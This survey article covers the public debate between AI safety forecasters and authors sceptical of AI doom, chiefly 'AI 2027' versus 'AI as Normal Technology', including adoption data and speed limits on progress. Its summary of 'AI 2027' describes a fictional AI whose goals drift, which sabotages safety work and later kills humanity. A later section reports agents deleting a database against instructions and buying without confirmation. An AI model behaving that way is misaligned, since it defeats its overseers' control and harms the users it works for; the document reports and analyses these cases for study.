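# Public debates between AI safety researchers and authors of books sceptical of AI doom

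## Who argued with whom, and over which books

The public debate over AI doom is about whether advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. The worry is decades old, but it reached a mass audience only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The next year, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Morris (2026) notes in *VET*, a study of American talk about AI, that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, although headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near.

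Several authors have written books that reject or discount the warning of AI doom, and they have argued about it with AI safety researchers in podcasts, magazines, newsletters and open letters. "Sceptic" is a poor name for some of them. Morris sorts opinions by how favourable people are to AI, how capable they think it is and how fast they expect it to change things. People who rate AI as highly capable usually expect rapid change, but she finds an exception in the outlook she calls Normalcy, which holds that AI may become very capable and society may still take decades to absorb it. The best-documented part of the debate is about this outlook.

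### P(doom), alignment and cruxes

*P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe on that scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), puts his at nearly 100%, by Morris's account, while the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has at various times given 10%, 20% and 50%. Nobody has a procedure for measuring this probability, and some participants won't give a figure.

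*Alignment* means training an AI system so that its behaviour fits human values and intentions. This is hard because nobody writes a modern AI's behaviour line by line. Developers can train a model on a list of rules but, as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) explains, they cannot then look inside to check that the model has adopted them. An honest model and a model that has learned to look honest may pass the same tests. *Control*, the other approach, means limiting what a system can do, whatever its aims, through outside means such as monitoring and restricted permissions.

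A *crux* is a point of disagreement that, if settled, would change a person's wider conclusion. Two people can argue for a long time about something that is a crux for only one of them. The blogger Scott Alexander, for instance, treats the prospect of self-improving AI as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had hardly discussed the subject because the obstacles they have in mind lie outside the AI system and would remain even if it improved itself.

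### The authors of the books

Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there when they published *AI Snake Oil* (2024). Most of the book deals with AI already on sale, especially software marketed as predicting what individuals will do, which they think mostly fails. One chapter discusses the existential threat from AI. In April 2025 they published an essay about the longer term, "AI as Normal Technology", which they intended from the start to expand into their next book, planned for 2027. The essay drew so many readers that they renamed their newsletter after it. Their opponents have therefore mostly argued with the essay rather than the book.

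Both men object to being called sceptics. They compare AI to electricity in the essay's second sentence, and say that only inside "the Silicon Valley bubble" could anyone think their view sceptical. They have kept to this position since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and announce a research organisation, STABL, to study what slows its effects on society.

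Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long held that the neural networks behind current AI cannot reason reliably. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued this in *Rebooting AI* (2019). In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), Marcus focused on the companies and called for strong regulation, so he is often closer to the safety researchers on policy than to the other authors discussed here.

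Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued against AI doom in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), writing that fear of a hostile superintelligence confuses intelligence with the desire to dominate. The book appeared more than four years before ChatGPT, so he was mostly discussing hypothetical machines. He returned to the subject in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the magazine *Quillette*. In a line above the letter, the magazine granted that the dangers of AI are real but added that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

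Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025). They reject the term AI itself. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor almost as much as with the doomers. Narayanan and Kapoor want useful AI to spread, whereas Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call it untenable to admit the harms and still make room for responsible use.

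### The people who warn

"AI safety researcher" is also a loose label that covers many forecasters, such as Daniel Kokotajlo. He worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Much of his reputation comes from a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted the next five years of AI more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

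In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) admires Kokotajlo's forecast but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he predicted a wave of AI-made propaganda that never arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its social effects were wrong even in direction. They report that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast with one of them. The concession weakened his case, since the two sides disagree mostly about social effects.

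His colleague Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Before founding the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, Thomas Larsen did technical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Ajeya Cotra became known for a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which she compared the computing power used in training AI with that of the human brain to estimate when AI might transform the economy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction.

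Scott Alexander and Liron Shapira, two of the most active debaters on this side, are not laboratory researchers. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. He rewrote the drafts of "AI 2027" to make them more engaging and disclaims credit for the forecast itself. Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a show on which he argues with guests about the risk.

### The two texts of April 2025

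"AI 2027" is an almost month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain uses them for AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would with human staff alone. In February 2027 China steals the company's best model. In March OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September a successor, Agent-4, has sped up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold. Researchers call this process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, *recursive self-improvement*. Agent-4's aims have drifted from what its makers intended, because its training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee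 of company and government officials must then decide whether to slow down while a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending they race on. *Superintelligence*, meaning AI better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027, builds successors that serve its own goals, comes to run the economy and the state, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer method, and get AI that turns out to be aligned.

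The authors meant this as a forecast, though people often misread what kind. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, which is compatible with thinking a later date more likely than not. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* gives medians at publication of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen, for AI that matches top humans across the board. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The finer details are less likely still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the plot. He also said that the team had tried for some time to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but could not make one realistic, so the hopeful branch depends on luck.

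The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April 2025. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the making of products, and both from *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use along with the changes in work, organisations and law that this requires. Each stage has its own pace, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades. Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same title likewise say that AI will transform society "Over decades". The two expect people and organisations to keep control of AI far more advanced than today's, and a growing share of human work to consist of exercising that control. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. On readiness for catastrophe,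 the slides summarise the essay's view as "We have work to do but we're on track." After discussing accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, the essay recommends *resilience*, which means strengthening society's defences against harm rather than stopping the technology's development or spread.

A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still do harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) lists the harms that would be normal by historical standards, all of which came with railways and coal mines: investment bubbles, monopolies that governments have to break up or restrain, workers losing their trades, and years of dangerous practice before regulators catch up.

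The two texts are hard to compare because only one makes dated predictions. Kokotajlo's group wanted readers to be able to check, years later, who had been right. When the group asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, they answer "pretty much like the world in 2025", and they regard scenario-writing as useful only to people who already hold the other worldview. They also say that their thesis does not depend on AI hitting a technical wall, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept it. That is consistent, but it means that most of the evidence AI companies produce cannot test the thesis. The test depends instead on how people use the systems, and that evidence is slower to arrive and harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

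The columnist Ezra Klein treated the two texts as rival visions of the coming years, and others followed him. Not everyone accepted the pairing. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a lecture to Italian political scientists, reduces the dispute to how fast AI will matter and whether it will have a will of its own. It objects that neither camp has much to offer on what AI will do to markets, bureaucracies and politics.

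### The exchanges

Participants have also argued about the format of these debates. By September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations within a year. They prefer these to written rebuttals because each side can ask naive questions, knowing that an editor will tidy the text before anyone else reads it. They declined to answer Alexander's critique of their essay point by point, saying that he had mostly talked past them and that they would do the same to him. A two-day workshop in July 2025 led instead to a joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen co-wrote.

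Pinker and Alexander were less gentle with each other. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker refused, calling the format confrontational, and wrote his open letter. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, and said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's writing on AI was dishonourable. Pinker replied at length in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Bender and Hanna have made their case mainly in their own book, podcast and newsletter, so they are not in the table.

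| Date | Participants | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Cotra and Narayanan | Edited dialogue |
| 2025 | Marcus and Shapira | Podcast |
| 2025 | Marcus, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks | Podcast |
| By September 2025 | Kokotajlo and one of the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" | Podcast |
| July 2025 | Alexander on "AI as Normal Technology" | Written rebuttal |
| 9 September 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor, partly in reply to Alexander | Newsletter essay |
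| 12 November 2025 | Kapoor and colleagues, from both camps | Joint statement |
| 26 September 2026 | Pinker to Alexander | Open letter |
| 6 October 2026 | Alexander to Pinker | Open letter |
| 23 November 2026 | Pinker in reply to Alexander | Long essay |

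## How quickly AI spreads through the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy, while Kokotajlo thinks it will take about a year once superintelligence exists. They disagree less about the present than one might expect, and much of their argument is over which people and institutions to watch.

### Four stages and the electric factory

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their model from an older theory of how innovations spread. They divide the path from a new AI method to its economic effects into four stages. For each stage, Narayanan's slides list an example from software, the main causes of delay and a way to measure progress.

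| Stage | Example | Measure | Causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Last-mile problems; systems do less dependably than they do at their best |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

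An AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but a firm that wants to profit from it may have to reorganise its work, retrain its staff and wait for a law to change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said that this adaptation takes decades and had not really started, even in software engineering, where people took up AI early. His guess, which he called speculation, is that firms will stop buying off-the-shelf software and have AI write their own, which might leave software companies with little to do.

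Narayanan's main historical example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, belts and gears carried power from one huge engine to the machines. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine and kept everything else, which did not work. Electric power can reach a machine anywhere in the factory, so the gains came when owners rearranged the whole floor around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. He says this took 40 years. Narayanan thinks people in the AI industry are repeating the factory owners' mistake when they describe agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, as "drop-in replacements" for workers.

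The history of electrification supports Narayanan less than it seems to. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who blamed factories' delay in electrifying largely on money, since the old plants still worked and it did not pay to replace them. An office adopting a chatbot has no such equipment to replace. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared American industries and counties between 1890 and 1940, using their distance from early hydroelectric plants, and found that electricity raised output per worker quickly, contrary to the usual account. Both may be right, since a factory can wait decades to electrify and then gain quickly. If so, the history is better evidence for slow adoption than for slow gains after adoption. Narayanan's argument depends on slow gains after adoption, because people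 have adopted AI quickly.

### The evidence for slowness

For decisions with serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their earlier paper *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these tools apply regression, a decades-old statistical technique, to a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods were rare, and they found no transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. They concluded that use in these fields lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

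The count is good evidence about one kind of software but weaker evidence about caution, because the authors' own book suggests another explanation. If nobody can predict individual lives well, buyers gain little from a newer method.

Their other example is a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. This is a good reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly, but it also shows that these hospitals adopted the tool too quickly.

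The essay's best-known figures are that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Both come from a survey that the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) describe in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* as the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use. The 40% covers people aged 18 to 64. Employed people answer whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. The 40% therefore counts someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who works with one all day, a problem the hours figure corrects.

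Narayanan and Kapoor also give a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Nobody had measured the extra output, and the range looks like a calculation from an assumed gain per hour, because both ends are exactly a quarter of the figures for hours.

Those who argue that AI is spreading quickly often cite a comparison from the same survey. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology and how much more a PC cost.

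### Alexander's reply

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2025, Scott Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most conservative users of AI, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast it spreads. His opening example is the chatbot Grok, which had started calling itself "MechaHitler" two days before he and his colleagues began writing, after what he describes as an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

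Alexander considers the sepsis tool a relic of the 2010s. To use a tool like that, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect it to its records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan. Alexander is a doctor, and says that he and growing numbers of his colleagues do this regularly. He says AI is easy to fit into almost any job because it is so general and in some ways so like a person. He adds that individuals can start using it without asking their institution, often against its rules.

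He also doubts that hours are the right measure. The average person spends a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a disastrous tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. Several news outlets had suggested that something like this happened with President Trump's tariffs of April 2025, because people who asked popular chatbots got a similar formula, but the government denied it.

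The last part of the reply matters most to the forecast in "AI 2027", which depends mainly on early adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and are unusually good at using their own products. For government, Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of public employees used AI daily or several times a week. For the military, he points to $800 million in contracts that the Defense Department had just signed with four AI companies, which "AI 2027" had not expected until late 2026. However, a contract shows intent to use AI and is little evidence of how much the armed forces depend on it.

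### What the 76% measured

Alexander's most striking number is that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It matches a 2024 poll of a little over 100 physicians by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. AHA's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) notes that only physicians who already used general-purpose language models could take part. The poll therefore found that three quarters of doctors who used chatbots used them for clinical decisions, but it did not measure how many doctors used chatbots.

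Broader surveys gave much lower figures. In Verasight's *Physicians Survey* of 840 doctors in 2025, 54% did not use AI in their practice and 21% used it to support clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American Medical Association surveys, which found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Alexander was more accurate about the direction of change. mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to 81%* reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 doctors in the association's 2026 survey used AI professionally, up from roughly 40% in 2023. Their most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, which is closer to reading a textbook than to handing over a diagnosis. Even so, a one-point rise in a single use was a poor guide to later adoption.

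### "Deployment is not diffusion"

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they called the debate over speed "surreal" and complained that each side grew more certain as more evidence arrived. They mainly argued that companies can deploy a new capability to millions of people overnight, but its diffusion depends on who uses it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are keen users themselves, called the number "pretty depressing".

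This example is less one-sided than they suggest. The guide also reports that the release of GPT-5, which chooses the model for the user, dramatically increased the use of thinking models. That fits the four stages, since a better product removed an obstacle. It also shows how quickly low use can rise when the obstacle is having to choose a model from a menu.

The sceptics are more convincing when they criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until one's friends join, Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee, and ChatGPT apparently took another year to get from 100 million to 200 million users. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work.

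They reply that most tasks in a risky profession such as medicine are mundane. Many doctors who use AI have it transcribe dictated notes. Even an unreliable chatbot can catch errors when doctors use it for a second opinion. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from letting AI make the decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they had been wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a bias people have about any change they live through. Early internet users had years to get used to the idea while computers became cheaper, but people have to decide whether to use a new AI capability as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel much faster. They did not address Alexander's narrower claim about government and the military. On the AI companies,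 they answered that the obstacles lie outside the laboratory.

### A year to transform the economy

Kokotajlo had already argued to Narayanan that AI would bring rapid change when they spoke in June 2025 on the Bankless podcast *LIMITLESS* (2025). When Narayanan said that AI was changing people's work more slowly than many had predicted, Kokotajlo replied that the pace was about what he had predicted. He expected the economy to look basically the same in 2027 as in 2025. AI companies would be making rapid progress internally, but the rest of the world would not yet feel it.

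He expects the break to come with superintelligence. Bottlenecks would remain, since factories take time to build and assembly lines rarely work on the first try, but he thinks a large population of superintelligent AIs could fully automate the economy in about one year instead of twenty.

Kokotajlo bases his estimate on the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to build planes. He assumes that fear of losing to China would produce similar urgency, with the president cutting regulations and setting up special economic zones. He then asks how much faster than people the AIs could carry out such a conversion. In many fields the best performers are several times faster than ordinary professionals, and he sees no reason for the limit to be just above the best human so far. He judges that SpaceX makes progress about five times faster than Boeing. If superintelligent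 managers outdid SpaceX by a similar margin, the conversion might take a third or a fifth as long as it did in wartime.

Narayanan replied that speeding up one step makes another step the bottleneck. People once expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times more productive because nobody would have to go to the library to look up a fact, but that was only one part of the work. Similarly, having a very fast surgeon does not make the whole hospital fast. He said the slowest task sets the pace of a job, and the least productive sector sets the pace of the economy. He also found it hard to reconcile Kokotajlo's idea of managers who are several times faster with Kokotajlo's concession that AI might only ever be slightly better than the best people in some fields, such as writing.

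Kokotajlo said that this varies by field and that bottlenecks can sometimes be avoided. More importantly, SpaceX has to design, test, buy equipment and debug its production line just as Boeing does, so the factor of five already includes the bottlenecks. This answers the surgeon example well, but it is weaker for the whole economy, because SpaceX could buy what it needed from suppliers working at a normal pace. The factor is also a guess based on one pair of companies. Kokotajlo said that his group had analysed the speed-up in detail only for AI research and had done nothing comparable for rocketry or plumbing.

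Narayanan also objected to the wartime comparison on political grounds. A country chooses to go onto a war footing, and he worried that "AI 2027" would encourage the race it describes. Kokotajlo said that if he regretted the scenario on his deathbed, this would probably be why, but he was betting that the companies were heading for that race anyway and that a public warning would do more good than harm.

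Near the end of this exchange, Kokotajlo summarised the disagreement in two parts, saying that Narayanan did not expect superintelligence soon and did not think it would transform the economy that fast even if it came. Narayanan agreed with this summary.

### Adoption and work hours in 2026

The economists behind the 40% figure now repeat their survey every quarter. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports their finding that 54.6% of working-age adults had used generative AI by August 2025, up from 44.6% in August 2024. The 40% was the survey's first published figure for August 2024. Use at work grew more slowly, from 33.3% to 37.4%.

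Time saved is the more useful measure. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) shows it rising from 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026. The essay's 0.5 to 3.5% counts hours in which people used AI, so its productivity estimate is a closer comparison. If workers turned all the time they saved into output, the gain would be about two and a half times the top of that estimate. But Poleg, who tracks the same series, points out that workers report the savings themselves, and some presumably don't spend the saved time on more work.

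A newer study of particular tasks by the same group, Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), found that at least one in five workers use AI in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks. The St. Louis Fed's summary of the study, published under the same title (2026), calls adoption widespread but "shallow", because at least half of workers use AI in just 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks. Some people use AI for far more of their work than others in similar jobs, as one would expect from Alexander's picture of bold individuals. It is not yet clear whether the others will catch up.

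The differences between industries support Narayanan's position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI has spread faster in the United States than the internet did, but reported use ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. If the slowest sectors hold back the whole economy, their adoption rates matter more than the average. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of how firms use ChatGPT, also warns that rapid adoption doesn't necessarily mean an immediate change in productivity, since firms are still learning where AI fits into their work.

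None of this refutes Kokotajlo, who expected slow change at this stage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the data fit two interpretations. Fast uptake with little effect on the economy as a whole could mean that AI is slow to integrate, or it could be the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend time and money on a technology before it pays off.

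### Why coding agents had not replaced engineers

Software is a harder test for Narayanan and Kapoor, because coding agents are capable, programmers adopted them quickly and few regulations restrict their use. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, which the two published in their newsletter in June 2026, begins with layoffs that companies or journalists had attributed to AI. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. Intuit cut 3,000, and its chief executive denied that the cuts had anything to do with AI.

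Narayanan and Kapoor also checked official filings. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation played a part. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 workers out of about 25,000. They acknowledge that companies may under-report.

Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment, however, as the two authors say themselves, because a firm that needs fewer engineers usually hires fewer and lets people leave. They cite stronger evidence from Federal Reserve economists, who found that software employment was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study could not count people who went to work for themselves. Even so, three points a year is a lot, since over three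 years it would leave the profession 8 or 9% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

They explain this by dividing software work into three layers. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into a customer's systems and taking responsibility when it fails. Agents have cut the time it takes to write code. In the July keynote Narayanan said that writing code was perhaps a third of the job to begin with, and that the work before and after it was arguably growing. As in his surgeon example, this limits the gain. If writing code is a third of the work and AI makes it instantaneous, a team can produce at most one and a half times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Lines of code are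 a crude measure, since agents can write more than necessary, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

They also expect demand for software to grow, because people want more of it when it becomes cheaper. The number of American programmers has risen from almost none in 1950 to millions. An engineer's job would come to resemble a crane operator's, with the machine doing the heavy lifting and a person in control. They accept that many individual engineers may still struggle.

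The "won't" in Narayanan and Kapoor's title depends on people continuing to decide and deliver. For now, AI agents are too unreliable to replace people in those roles. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if the technical barriers disappear, society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms. That is partly a recommendation, and a company under pressure from a competitor may not follow it. Kokotajlo's superintelligence would by definition be better than any engineer at deciding what to build and checking the result, so the argument works against him only if people refuse to let it take over those tasks. Narayanan's claim in July was more guarded than the title. He said his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example.

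## Whether learning from the real world limits AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor expect useful AI products to take a long time to build, in addition to the time people take to adopt them. They argue that an AI system must learn much of what it needs by doing real work, where practice is slow and mistakes can lose money or kill people. They call this constraint a *speed limit*. The fullest debate about it is *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, in which Cotra and Narayanan questioned each other for the magazine *Asterisk* in April 2025.

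### Self-driving cars and AlphaZero

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a ladder. Each rung reduces the effort programmers need to get a computer to do a new task. Machine learning let them supply examples instead of writing out rules, and large language models made it almost trivial to build a translation app. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed little more than a description of chess and enough computing power. It played against itself and within hours was better than any human.

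Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, and its makers use the data from those drives to improve the software further. This took over two decades. AlphaZero could lose any number of games without harming anyone, but a car company has to be fairly sure that its car is safe before sending it onto harder roads, so each round can move the car onto only slightly harder roads than the last.

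Booking travel and answering customers are much less dangerous than driving, but Narayanan and Kapoor think mistakes in these tasks are still too serious for a company to let an agent learn freely from them. Narayanan told Cotra that programmers won't always have to write code for rare cases, since AI can learn to handle them, but he expects this learning will often happen "within real organizations doing real tasks". As Cotra summarised it, developers have to both wait for the data and find people willing to be guinea pigs.

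The essay adds that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. AI may therefore have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm, and privacy rules may stop firms from pooling what their systems learn. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies won't allow anyone to scale up quickly.

Laboratory tests can miss failures that are obvious later. Epic's sepsis tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was recorded in old data but came too late to be useful on a ward. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Both cases support the claim that systems need real-world testing, but they are weaker evidence that such testing takes decades, since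 users found the chatbot's problem almost at once.

In the dialogue, Narayanan distinguished the consequences of errors from the difficulty of collecting data. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report, more useful than shopping agents because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph more easily than a shopper can return a bad purchase.

### Cotra's challenge

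Cotra asked what would happen if AI systems could transfer skills from settings where practice is easy to get. An AI company might then do most of its training on games, code and simulations, and need only a little real experience at the end. As an illustration, she suggested that 10 million practice runs on video games might cut the number of real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. The need for real examples would still limit the speed of progress, but a thousand times less.

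Narayanan agreed that this was the right thing to watch, though his intuition was against it. He likes to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model, letting it go first and winning every time. When he asked one why he was so good, it replied that he must be good at reading robot minds. It missed that players normally move at the same moment, whereas in a chat they take turns. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly identified that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but still mixed up the turns. He called this a toy example and said he would change his view if someone showed that better reasoning could make up for a poor grasp of context.

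They also disagreed about why agents were unreliable. The *capability-reliability gap* is the difference between what an AI system can do at its best and what it does reliably. Narayanan recalled that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected working agents within a week, because they thought only capability was missing. Cotra worried that talk of a gap gives the impression that AI is already capable enough and that developers just have to remove its errors one by one, using huge amounts of data. She suspected that AI lacked one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting its own mistakes and learning from few examples. She thought it might become reliable quite suddenly if it reached human level at those.

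Narayanan still thought the gap would most likely take a long time to close, but conceded that this was "not logically required". The speed limit is therefore a forecast about how AI will develop, which evidence could overturn, and Cotra spent much of the dialogue asking him what that evidence would be.

### Teenagers learn to drive in months

In his reply with the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander says that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. He thinks AI takes longer because it has poor *data efficiency*, meaning it learns less from each example. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's decades-long loops depend on an assumption he considers unjustified, that future AI will never be more data-efficient than today's, or at least never more so than people.

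Alexander's argument is a good reply to the claim that learning needs a lot of data. It also partly answers the claim about costly errors, because a system that needs a thousandth of the practice will make far fewer of them as it learns. But teenagers learn to drive quickly because they transfer what they learned from about 16 years of moving around and guessing what other people will do. His argument therefore depends on Cotra being right about transfer.

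Alexander's example weakens the claim that learning must be slow more than the claim that testing must be slow, because people would still need to find out whether they could trust the system once it had learned. A teenager practises beside an adult who can take over, and an examiner can grant a licence after a short test because people who pass it tend to be alike in ways that the test doesn't check. Nobody can assume this about AI. If a system fails badly once in a million trips, 20 hours of driving will almost certainly not reveal it, however fast the system learns. A company can shorten the wait by testing many cars at once, but only if regulators and the public let it, and they are likely to be more willing after it has shown that the cars are safe.

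He applies the same reasoning to social science, noting that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day and asking how data-efficient it would have to be to learn something useful from them. But those conversations are with real users, so learning from them would mean that AI can learn very quickly from deployment, not that it doesn't need deployment.

### Measuring reliability

When Cotra and Narayanan spoke, nobody had thoroughly measured the capability-reliability gap. Narayanan's group at Princeton has since tried to in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper opens with failures such as an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleting a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent buying something without asking its user to confirm.

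Most benchmarks report only accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent gets right. Narayanan explained in his July 2026 keynote, which he posted in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that accuracy doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. An agent with 70% accuracy might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it "pretty useless" to deploy.

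The team borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and split them into twelve metrics:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- *Robustness* is whether it still works when a tool breaks, data arrives in another format or the user rephrases the request.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how well it did.
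- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

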